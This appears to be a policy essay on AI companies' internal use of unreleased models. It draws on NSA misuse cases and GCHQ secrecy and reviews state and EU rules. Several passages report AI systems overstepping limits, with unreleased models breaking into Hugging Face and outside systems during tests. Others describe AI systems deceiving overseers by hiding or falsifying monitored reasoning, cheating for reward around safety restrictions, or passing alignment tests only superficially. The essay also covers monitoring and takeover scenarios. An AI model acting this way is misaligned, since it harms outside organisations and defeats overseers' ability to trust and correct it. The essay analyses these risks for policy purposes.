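| Civilian abroad | Targeted a number from her husband's phone and collected his calls, 2004 | She reported it, 2004 | Resigned before dismissal |
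| Civilian abroad | Targeted nine women's numbers and listened to calls, about 1998 to 2003 | A woman he was sleeping with suspected it, 2003 | Suspended without pay; resigned before any discipline |
| Civilian abroad | Targeted three women, 2001 to 2003 | The agency discovered it, by unstated means | Resigned before any discipline |
| Civilian abroad | Accessed two foreigners' communications | Polygraph | Reprimand, ten days' suspension without pay, loss of a recommended promotion |
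| Civilian abroad | Targeted her boyfriend and other foreigners, 2011 | She reported it during another investigation, 2011 | Resigned before any discipline |
| Military, in the US | Searched for a former girlfriend's six email addresses, 2005 | Audit, four days later | Lower grade, half pay for two months, 45 days' restriction and extra duty |
| Civilian, in the US | Repeatedly searched for his girlfriend's number, 2005 to 2006 | Compliance office, 2006 | Resigned before dismissal |
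| Civilian, in the US | Searched for information on an intelligence target's relative, 2008 | Audit, 2008 | Written reprimand |
| Military, abroad | Searched his wife's communications, 2009 | Audit, 2009 | Lower rank, half pay for two months, 45 days' extra duty, loss of access |
| Military, abroad | Searched a country's phone numbers to help learn its language, 2009 | Audit, 2009 | Access suspended |

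At least seven of the cases involved a spouse or a current or former partner. As far as the letter shows, none involved money. The employees wanted to know whether a husband was unfaithful or a girlfriend might get them into trouble, and they had a tool they could use to find out.

Audits found four of the cases, all in the year they happened. Five others emerged only through an employee's admission or a polygraph, in one case seven years later. Audits or the compliance office found all five cases that didn't involve civilians abroad, but the letter doesn't credit an audit with finding any of the seven that did. This may be because several of the overseas cases were older and auditing later improved, but the letter doesn't explain the difference. There were probably more than twelve cases, since so many of the known ones depended on a confession.

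The penalties for misusing NSA surveillance were light. Of the 12 workers in the inspector general's letter, seven, all civilians who were free to leave, retired or resigned before the agency disciplined them. AP's *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) overstates this by reporting that workers could retire before punishment in "nearly every case". The inspector general's office or other agencies sent six cases to the Justice Department, and the letter mentions no convictions. An employee who profits from an unreleased AI model could also resign before any discipline, and would keep the profit unless someone sued.

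Preventing misuse is harder than auditing it. In the first case, the system blocked the man's search for his own home number, because it belonged to an American, but let him look up his girlfriend's. The Washington Times (2022) quotes a later inspector general's report that found the NSA had not finished a control to warn analysts of a possible violation before a search ran. Misuse for personal reasons also continued. The Brennan Center's *PCLOB Report Reveals New Abuses of FISA Section 702* (2023) describes searches for a prospective tenant of an analyst's rental property and for two people an analyst had met through online dating.

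An NSA auditor can ask why an analyst assigned to one country searched for a phone number in another. An auditor at an AI company would probably find less misuse, because a request an employee makes for personal reasons can look like an ordinary test.

### Twenty-four years of secrecy

Secrecy can do harm even when everyone with access behaves well. In the 1960s, two parties who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing keys was a huge task for the armed forces. James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, found a way, in principle, to avoid sharing a key first. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that the question came to him in bed one night and the proof took only a few minutes. He circulated the proof inside the agency in 1970.

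Making the idea practical took almost four more years. Several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful (Cocks, 2008, *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*). Clifford Cocks, then a 22-year-old recruit, heard about the problem one afternoon and solved it that evening, according to CIOL's *Secret coding inventors finally win recognition*.

In his method, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and openly sends the product, N. The sender turns a message M into a coded message C:

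C = M^N mod N

Here "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If P is 5 and Q is 7, N is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18. The recipient, who knows P and Q, can work out that the message is recovered by raising 18 to the 11th power and dividing by 35, which leaves a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper would have to find the two primes from N. This is easy for 35, but impractical for an ordinary computer if the primes are hundreds of digits long.

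Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, devised another method in 1974. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published essentially the same method in November 1976. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a close variant of Cocks's system, now known as RSA. GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until December 1997. Ellis had died a few days earlier, as Schneier (1998) notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*.

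The three British mathematicians went without credit for decades, and even later tributes have confused their roles. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* (2021), a page honouring them, credits Ellis with the 1973 system, although Ellis credited Cocks. Ellis also complained that people often credited him with Williamson's method because he had described it at internal meetings. When work is secret, few readers can correct such mistakes.

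The public lost less, because only 41 months passed between Cocks's solution and RSA, and the computers of the 1970s were too slow to make much use of either. The open researchers also went beyond GCHQ's work. Diffie and Hellman introduced digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, and NSA's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes their ideas as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet. Cocks says GCHQ had been worried about authentication, and that the Americans' first paper gave Ellis the solution. Open researchers also tested each other's ideas. Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a different system in 1978, and Shamir showed how to break it in 1982.

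Ellis defended secrecy by arguing that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. This is a serious argument for an intelligence agency, since publishing a good code also gives it to the people whose messages the agency wants to read. But GCHQ could not prevent others from having the same idea, so its secrecy gave it a lead of a few years in a technology it could not yet use.

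An AI developer's secrets may be harder to rediscover than GCHQ's. Diffie and Hellman needed no special equipment, whereas matching an unreleased frontier model takes a great deal of computing power. Only a few competitors can do that, and they have their own reasons for secrecy. The closest parallel to GCHQ's work is a better way of training models, since companies have been quick to announce proofs that their models find. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's public report because it feared speeding up other developers. Employees who invent better training methods may wait years for credit.

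### Keep a software flaw or report it?

Some secrets put the public at risk while a government keeps them. An agency that discovers a flaw in widely used software can report the flaw to the manufacturer, which can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break into an adversary's computers. If the agency keeps it secret, its own citizens remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

The US government decides whether to disclose software vulnerabilities it discovers or keep them secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the Obama administration established. In November 2017 the Trump administration published its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The review board has members from the Departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the Central Intelligence Agency, the White House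 budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat. If the board cannot agree, it votes, and a member who objects can take the dispute to the National Security Council.

The board considers four sets of interests when deciding whether the government should keep a flaw secret. The first is defence, which includes how widely people use the affected product, how much harm an attack could do, and whether users would install a fix. The others are the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations; the effect on American companies; and the effect on relations with other countries. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

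Whether to keep a flaw secret depends largely on how likely somebody else is to find it. A 10% chance each year becomes 41% over five years, and a 50% chance becomes 97%. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview raise the yearly chance, which weakens the case for keeping any flaw secret.

The government released the charter under pressure. The Washington Times (2017) reported growing concern about the government hoarding flaws after it lost control of classified hacking tools, which attackers then used widely. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, critics also wanted agencies to warn manufacturers about the flaws instead of exploiting them. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, replied that the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities", as quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure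 policy* (2017).

Outsiders cannot easily check Joyce's statement, because the flaws that agencies keep are secret. The NSA's position is also awkward, since it both manages the process and uses the flaws. The charter lets agreements with foreign governments or private companies restrict what agencies disclose, so an agency might buy knowledge of a flaw on terms that prevent it from warning anyone. Even so, departments that would rather see the flaw repaired have a formal say in the process. When Anthropic decided who should get a model that finds such flaws, it did not have to consult anyone with a different interest.

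### Who controls the secret

A company is freer than a government to decide what stays secret and for how long. Under the 2009 order, officials must set a date or event for declassification, usually within 10 or 25 years, and no information may remain classified indefinitely. A company can keep a model internal forever. It can also do so to stay ahead of competitors, whereas the order bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition.

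However, the government's formal checks can fail. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which can review classified surveillance data, revealed in 2023 the NSA searches for information about a tenant and people met through online dating. The board needs three of its five members to conduct oversight business, but it has had only one since 2025. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes an April staff report that praised Section 702 and suggested that the FBI might be searching for Americans' information too rarely. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as one member's work.

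Congress can also be a weak check. In June 2026 it was about to let Section 702 lapse, but collection under it could continue until the court's yearly authorisation ran out (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

Even with these failures, a government agency is more accountable than an AI company. Grassley received the details of all 12 NSA cases 15 days after he asked. An AI company could ignore the same request unless Congress issued a subpoena. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* seeks early access for officials through a voluntary framework. Officials would learn from that access what a model can do, but not how staff have used it.

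Copying the government's compartments would also make dangerous faults easier to miss. Suppose 2,000 employees use a model, and each has a 1% chance of noticing a particular fault. Someone will almost certainly notice it. With 200 users the chance is still 87%, but with 20 it is only 18%. If misuse is proportional to the number of users, cutting from 2,000 to 200 removes 90% of it, which is worth the added risk of missing the fault. Cutting from 200 to 20 removes only another 9% of the original total and makes the fault much easier to miss.

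The figures are invented, but the AI and cryptography cases both fit the pattern. Anthropic learned of Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour only after staff were widely using the model. At GCHQ, studies failed for years before one more person heard about the problem. Small compartments also reduce the number of people who can object. Under the 2009 order, only people with authorised access may formally challenge a classification, so a programme with 20 members has at most 20 potential challengers, most of whom probably work on the programme.

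## What rules cover internal use today?

Several laws now require large AI developers to assess whether internal use of their models could cause a catastrophe, but companies still decide which employees may use an unreleased model and what they may do with it. No law controls access to these models the way American classification rules control access to secrets, by specifying who may see them, for what purpose and for how long.

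### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, was the first of three similar state laws. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company that gives a model to all its employees has not deployed it. A developer must publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, only when it deploys a model. Anthropic would therefore never have to publish one for Model 2 if it kept the model inside the company.

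Separate duties cover internal use. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews a model's risks before deciding to "use it extensively internally", and how it manages the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also cover how the company protects unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

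A single incident counts as "catastrophic" only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days and state whether internal use was involved. The category covers only catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The cyberattacks that Anthropic's models carried out during internal tests would probably not qualify if nobody was hurt, the damage was well below $1 billion and the models deceived nobody at Anthropic.

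The public learns little from these reports. The summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. From January 2027 the state must publish anonymised information about incidents each year, but it doesn't have to for the summaries. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at its listing, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

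### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which uses the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

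| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Review before extensive internal use | Yes | Yes | Framework must address internal-use risks |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
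| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. Its law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience reading confidential reports from companies.

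Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the law and assess its internal controls. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

### Does a company's own use count in the EU?

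The EU AI Act does not state clearly whether it covers internal deployment. It distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software and tools that people need to use it. The Act applies to companies that place either one on the EU market. It also applies to companies that put a *system* into service, which the Act defines to include supplying it "for own use in the Union".

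A coding agent that a developer gives to its staff in Paris seems to fit that definition, as Pistillo (2026) argues in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. It is harder to show that the Act covers the model inside the agent, because the duties on large-scale ("systemic") risk apply to models, but the article on scope mentions putting into service only for systems.

Pistillo connects the two through recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. This would cover most internal deployment, because a model needs tools before it can edit code or run an experiment.

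The same recital also contains the best argument against coverage. It exempts a company's own model from the duties on models if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to supplying its customers, and if people's rights are not affected. A model that only schedules staff meetings would probably qualify. The case is weaker for a model that writes the code for a company's chatbot or generates training data for its next product. The company could argue that such work is useful but not essential, because staff could have done it with an older model.

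The case for coverage is stronger, at least for a model that staff use to build products. Guidelines from the European Commission also support coverage, as they list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. But the question remains open, and both sides rely on a recital, which can help interpret the articles but cannot override them.

The Act might apply even if a company let only its American staff use a model. It also covers systems run abroad if people use their output in the EU, which could include research by the model that the staff sent to colleagues in Paris. It is uncertain how directly the output would have to reach Europe.

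The dispute matters most for models that never go on sale in the EU. Once a company sells a model there, its duties cover the model's whole life, including the period before release. The Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, commits its signatories to go ahead with developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Claude Fable 5's months inside Anthropic would therefore be relevant under the Code even if internal use alone did not trigger the Act. Model 2 has not been released, so the rules would not cover it in that case.

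### How far does the research exemption reach?

AI companies could also argue that their staff use unreleased models for research. One of the Act's two relevant exemptions covers research, testing and development *before* a company puts a model or system into service. It would apply when engineers test a snapshot, but not when they then use it for ordinary work.

The other exemption covers a model or system that a company built and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A small model that researchers train and use only to study how deception arises probably qualifies, but a general model that the company uses both to prove theorems and to repair billing software does not.

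Using a model to develop the next model is hard to classify because it is research with a commercial aim. Recital 25 separates scientific from product-oriented research but defines neither. Pistillo therefore turns to the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a chemical a year, and product-oriented research as work that helps to develop a product or improve production. By analogy, an experiment to understand a model's internal workings would be scientific, and a project to make better use of the company's chips would be product-oriented.

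The comparison gives a sensible answer in those cases but is less helpful elsewhere. Size is a poor test of whether work is scientific, as Pistillo acknowledges by citing the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator used for science. Purpose can also change. While doing basic research, a company might discover a new way for models to learn, then use it in every later product. Even so, a company could hardly claim the exemption for a model that most of its engineers use every day.

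### Three gaps, checked against later law

In January 2026, before New York signed its final text and Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the rules on internal deployment. They examined the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

One gap is that the rules' scope is unclear. California's law does not define "extensively", so a company could argue that 50 engineers using a model every day are still developing it. The final text of New York's law, published by the State Senate, keeps the same wording. The financial regulator could use its new powers to define the term, for example by number of users or amount of computing. The federal bill has a larger gap, because its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody.

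Timing is another problem, because internal models change continuously while the state laws require summaries every three months. Between summaries, each company decides which changes are large enough to disclose. At the recent pace of about 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's models gain about 7 points in three months, which is more than the average gap between the models available to its staff and those available to the public. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before partners got it, so that whole period could fall between two summaries. Illinois adopted the same three-month interval, so its law does not solve this problem.

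The EU's Code handles timing better in principle, because it ties new assessments to events such as giving a model more tools or computing power. But the developer decides whether such a change is material. A company that adds one small tool a week might never decide that it needs a new assessment.

Kwon and Casper also worried that regulators cannot see what happens inside a company. An internal model attracts none of the complaints, reviews and outside tests that a product on sale does. Officials receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and cannot check those summaries independently. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise criticised California's law for lacking verification. In Europe, regulators would receive a company's general safety framework for a purely internal model, but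 not the detailed report required for a model on the market.

Later laws have done the most to narrow this gap. New York and Illinois both require developers to register, so officials know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies use. Auditors in Illinois could discover that a company had given its staff a model without the review it promised in its own framework. However, they would be checking compliance, and the law does not necessarily require them to test the model. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Illinois also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, so outsiders may eventually learn something from the audits.

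Employees are the other source of information. California protects staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law. Illinois has stronger internal reporting duties than California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

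### Federal measures

The US government has focused on model releases. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out a licensing requirement, though Lawfare argues that the government's later actions amount to one in practice.

The 30 days are counted back from release, so they do not limit how long staff can use a model first. Under such a framework, officials could have received Mythos Preview on March 8, 2026, 30 days before its announcement and 12 days after Anthropic opened it to staff. They could have received Fable 5 on May 10, when staff had been using a model of the same class for almost 11 weeks. If a company never planned to release a model, the 30-day period would never begin.

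Controls on release can even increase the staff's lead. Brinton calculates that the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 in June did so. It is hard to tell how the government now uses its early access, because the administration was refusing to release details of the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

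The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to covering companies' internal affairs. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

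These commitments could affect internal use, but the reported terms set no conditions on it. "Internal controls" might include rules on which employees can use a new model and what the company records, or it might cover only procedures for approving a release. The January standards should settle this. The auditors are due a year before Illinois's, but a company does not face a fine for breaking a voluntary commitment.

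### What companies require of themselves

The state laws hold each company to its own framework, so their effect depends largely on what the company has promised. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, included three survey questions about internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai returned the survey. xAI did not, but it had answered the same questions in July 2025, as had Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI.

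| Company and date | Before broad staff use | Who gets access | Logs and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | A 24-hour alignment review for Mythos Preview | Most employees | Monitors staff use |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Outside safety tests finish only after broad staff use | Many teams, but Astra only in higher-security research environments from August 7 | An AI monitor reads the full conversations of standard internal coding agents |
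| Zhipu AI, July 2025 | Formal risk management, less strict than for release | Helpful-only versions only for staff with a research need, for a limited time | Keeps all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and analyses them |
| xAI, July 2025 | No formal requirements | No reported limit on helpful-only versions | Keeps all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days |

The table's entries for Anthropic and some of those for OpenAI come from the companies' own disclosures, and the rest come from the Future of Life Institute surveys. All of them are self-reported, and the answers from 2025 may be out of date.

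OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025, and again in 2026, that outside testers finished their work after broad internal deployment. This is the most revealing answer on testing, because a company has little reason to volunteer it. At least one other company reported finishing outside tests before broad internal deployment, so the better order is feasible. The index recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff get broad access.

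OpenAI has tightened other safeguards. In 2025 it said that only models with "Critical" abilities, the top level in its framework, needed extra protection during development. By 2026 it accepted that a model with "High" hacking ability, a lower level, could also be dangerous inside the company because it might copy itself out or sabotage research. OpenAI uses a powerful AI model to monitor an agent's reasoning, messages and actions. The monitor alerts the company if the agent does something the user did not intend or breaks security or compliance rules.

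That design suits an agent that disobeys its user. An employee who asks an agent to analyse shares for a personal account poses a different problem, because the agent is obeying its user. The monitor would flag the request only if it detected a breach of company policy. None of the survey's three questions covered personal use.

Anthropic has sometimes widened internal access in steps. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, describes several snapshots that staff used provisionally late in training, with "increasingly broad uptake" over time. The card does not specify who could use each snapshot.

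Company frameworks also set thresholds for models that could automate AI research, a danger that arises mainly inside AI companies. One threshold in Google's 2025 framework is a model that could fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at a similar cost. Google DeepMind has since updated its framework to cover internal deployment. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at the company could stop a deployment without executives' agreement.

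Companies can also weaken these promises. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. California's law does not prevent this, but a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state then enforces the new version, which gives companies a reason to promise less, although they may lose some trust by publicly weakening their commitments.

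### Catastrophe, careers and trading profits

The state laws and the EU's rules on powerful models are mainly about large-scale harm. They were not designed to decide who should benefit from early access, and they have little effect on who does.

California's rules on catastrophic risk would not cover an employee who made $50 million by trading with an unreleased model. The sum is far below the $1 billion threshold for damage, the employee supervised the model, and the law expressly excludes a fall in the value of shares from property damage. Securities law and the employer's policies would have to cover the trade instead. Colleagues who reported it would also lack the special protection for safety staff. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but trading on a model's analysis of companies' published accounts may break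 only a company rule.

Guidance on these laws comes closest to addressing private misuse when it covers insider threats. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, offers companies a common format for reports under the California, New York and EU rules. The format includes warning signs of staff misuse, mainly for confidential submission to regulators. The aim is to prevent serious harm, but the same records could help a company find an employee who used a model for profit.

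The laws do even less about professional advantage. California's transparency report must give a model's release date but not the date staff began using it, so readers cannot work out the lag. The law also does not require researchers to name an unreleased model in their papers. The EU's Code addresses company advantage slightly more directly, because its model reports must describe how a developer has used a model to build or test others. Regulators receive this information, but the requirement does not give competitors any access.

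One part of SB 53 tries to help outsiders by setting up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. The cluster would preferably be at the University of California. The plan is due by January 1, 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it. The cluster could narrow the gap in computing budgets between university researchers and AI company staff, but the researchers would still have to use models that developers had released.

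## Should companies use models that the public cannot?

No law requires a developer to release its best model or forbids its staff from using a model that the public cannot. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

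If a company continues to pause public releases while its staff move to better models, the capability gap between staff and the public widens. Delaying staff access as well keeps the gap from growing, but gives staff less time to find a model's faults before its release.

### The debate among staff

Unnamed sources told Mills that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release the newest internal models. Part of the concern is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. A capable model may learn to cheat for the reward, even if that means getting around safety restrictions. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide the written reasoning that developers monitor, or write a misleading version. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

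Some sources thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only products built on them, for example in science, mathematics or business software. Outsiders would then get some of the benefit, but the companies would decide what the models worked on, as OpenAI did when it chose the 4,000 mathematics problems for its October release.

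Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. This weakens the simplest defence of exclusive use, that a model cannot hurt the public if the public cannot use it. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might hold models back, but did not promise that staff would stop using them.

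Events in 2026 support the spokesperson's point. In July, unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models also entered outside systems during internal tests. The affected organisations had not agreed to take part. These incidents show that internal use can harm outsiders, but releasing the models might not have been safer, since a public model with the same faults would run in many more places.

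### The case against exclusive use

One objection is that a company can use its lead in AI to extend that lead. Stix and colleagues describe AI researchers as the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. The company whose models can do most of the researchers' work gains the most. Stix and colleagues expect such a company to offer less to outsiders over time, because secrecy protects its lead.

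Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, describes companies' incentives to keep models internal in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). A public release requires filters, a user interface, legal work and arrangements with cloud companies. The model also needs training in tasks such as slide design, which do little to help AI research. All of this takes time that the company could spend on the next model. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs, whereas internal use attracts less attention.

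There is some evidence that Anthropic is using a growing share of its AI itself. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from Situational Awareness, an investment fund. The letter estimates that Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. Its own use would therefore have grown more than fourfold relative to its customers' use. The letter also estimates that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and internal use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, not Anthropic's figures, but they fit OpenAI's reports of rapidly growing use by its own researchers.

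Developers have a financial reason to keep releasing models, at least for now. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and a developer earns back much of the cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Anthropic also has new shareholders who expect it to sell products. Patel's prediction depends on investors being willing to fund years of research with less revenue from customers, which they might do if they believed one company could win the whole market.

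Exclusive use could also concentrate power in a few people. Stix and colleagues worry that very rapid progress inside a company could give it great economic and political power before anybody outside noticed, which could disrupt democratic institutions. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how AI could help people seize power. Plotters have usually needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, any of whom might refuse. AI that could do the helpers' work would weaken this check, especially if the plotters' opponents lacked it.

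No known use of an unreleased model comes close to this, so the argument is about future models. It also depends on who has access inside the company, because a smaller group contains fewer people who might object, as with secret government programmes. A company that responds to safety fears by restricting its best model to a tiny group may therefore make a seizure of power easier. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the related complaint that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated.

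The third objection is that people cannot prepare for a model they have not seen. The forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions 1* predicts that AI will become more useful fairly smoothly inside AI companies but in jumps outside them. If a company releases a model every three months and its models improve by 15 points a year, each release is 3.75 points better than the last. At 30 points a year, each release is 7.5 points better, and if the company skips one, the next is 15 points better. Staff would see the gradual improvement, but schools, employers and governments would have to adjust to the whole jump at once.

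A company can reduce this problem by describing a model it does not release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a description is a poor substitute for access when nobody knows how to test for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on a company's alignment tests only because training taught them to pass. Outsiders with access to the model would find some faults that the company had missed.

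The public might also learn about a dangerous model too late. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a misaligned AI would be in a very strong position once it had taken over AI research. In the post's fictional scenario, this happens in late 2027, and by December the leaders of the company and the government defer to the AI's successor. A safety check at release would come after these events. The scenario may never happen, but the same timing problem applies to any danger that arises during research. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky uses that the public cannot see as well as public releases.

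### The case for holding a model back

The main benefit of letting staff use a model first is that they find faults, as they did with Mythos Preview. This justifies a period of monitored use before release, but not indefinite exclusive use, because staff eventually find most of the faults they are likely to find.

Holding a model back also gives defenders time. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have the model can fix 100 a week. If the company releases the model immediately, attackers can use it to look for all 1,000. If the company waits six weeks, only 400 are left, and after ten weeks there are none. The delay helps a lot in the first weeks but has no benefit after the tenth. In practice the benefit would fade more slowly, because many people are slow to install fixes.

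But this argument supports giving the model to defenders, not keeping it among staff. Anthropic's partners could repair their software only because the company shared Mythos Preview with them. Competition also limits the time available. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one company holds back a model that is good at hacking, a competitor may soon sell a similar one.

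Release also helps criminals and rivals. A company can withdraw a public model, but it cannot take back instructions the model has already given somebody. Rival developers, including those in countries that the US government wants to keep behind, could use the model for their own AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against halting development altogether, partly because authoritarian states must be stopped from building advanced AI first. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research, but this would help only to the extent that users could not get around the refusals.

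### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November essay proposes a law to do this. It would require companies to assess risks before they deploy a model internally as well as before they release it, and would let the government block either step if the danger to the public were unacceptable.

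The part that most affects staff is a limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei describes this as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to filter training data and make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model might build its successor without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow.

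He would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, according to a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

Research would continue during the wait, because staff could still use the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 10% faster than the one before. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do work that would take 54.5 days with the new one, so they lose 5.5 days per generation. If the new model makes research 50% faster, they lose 20 days. The rule therefore slows research most when models are improving fastest, which is when a limit is most useful.

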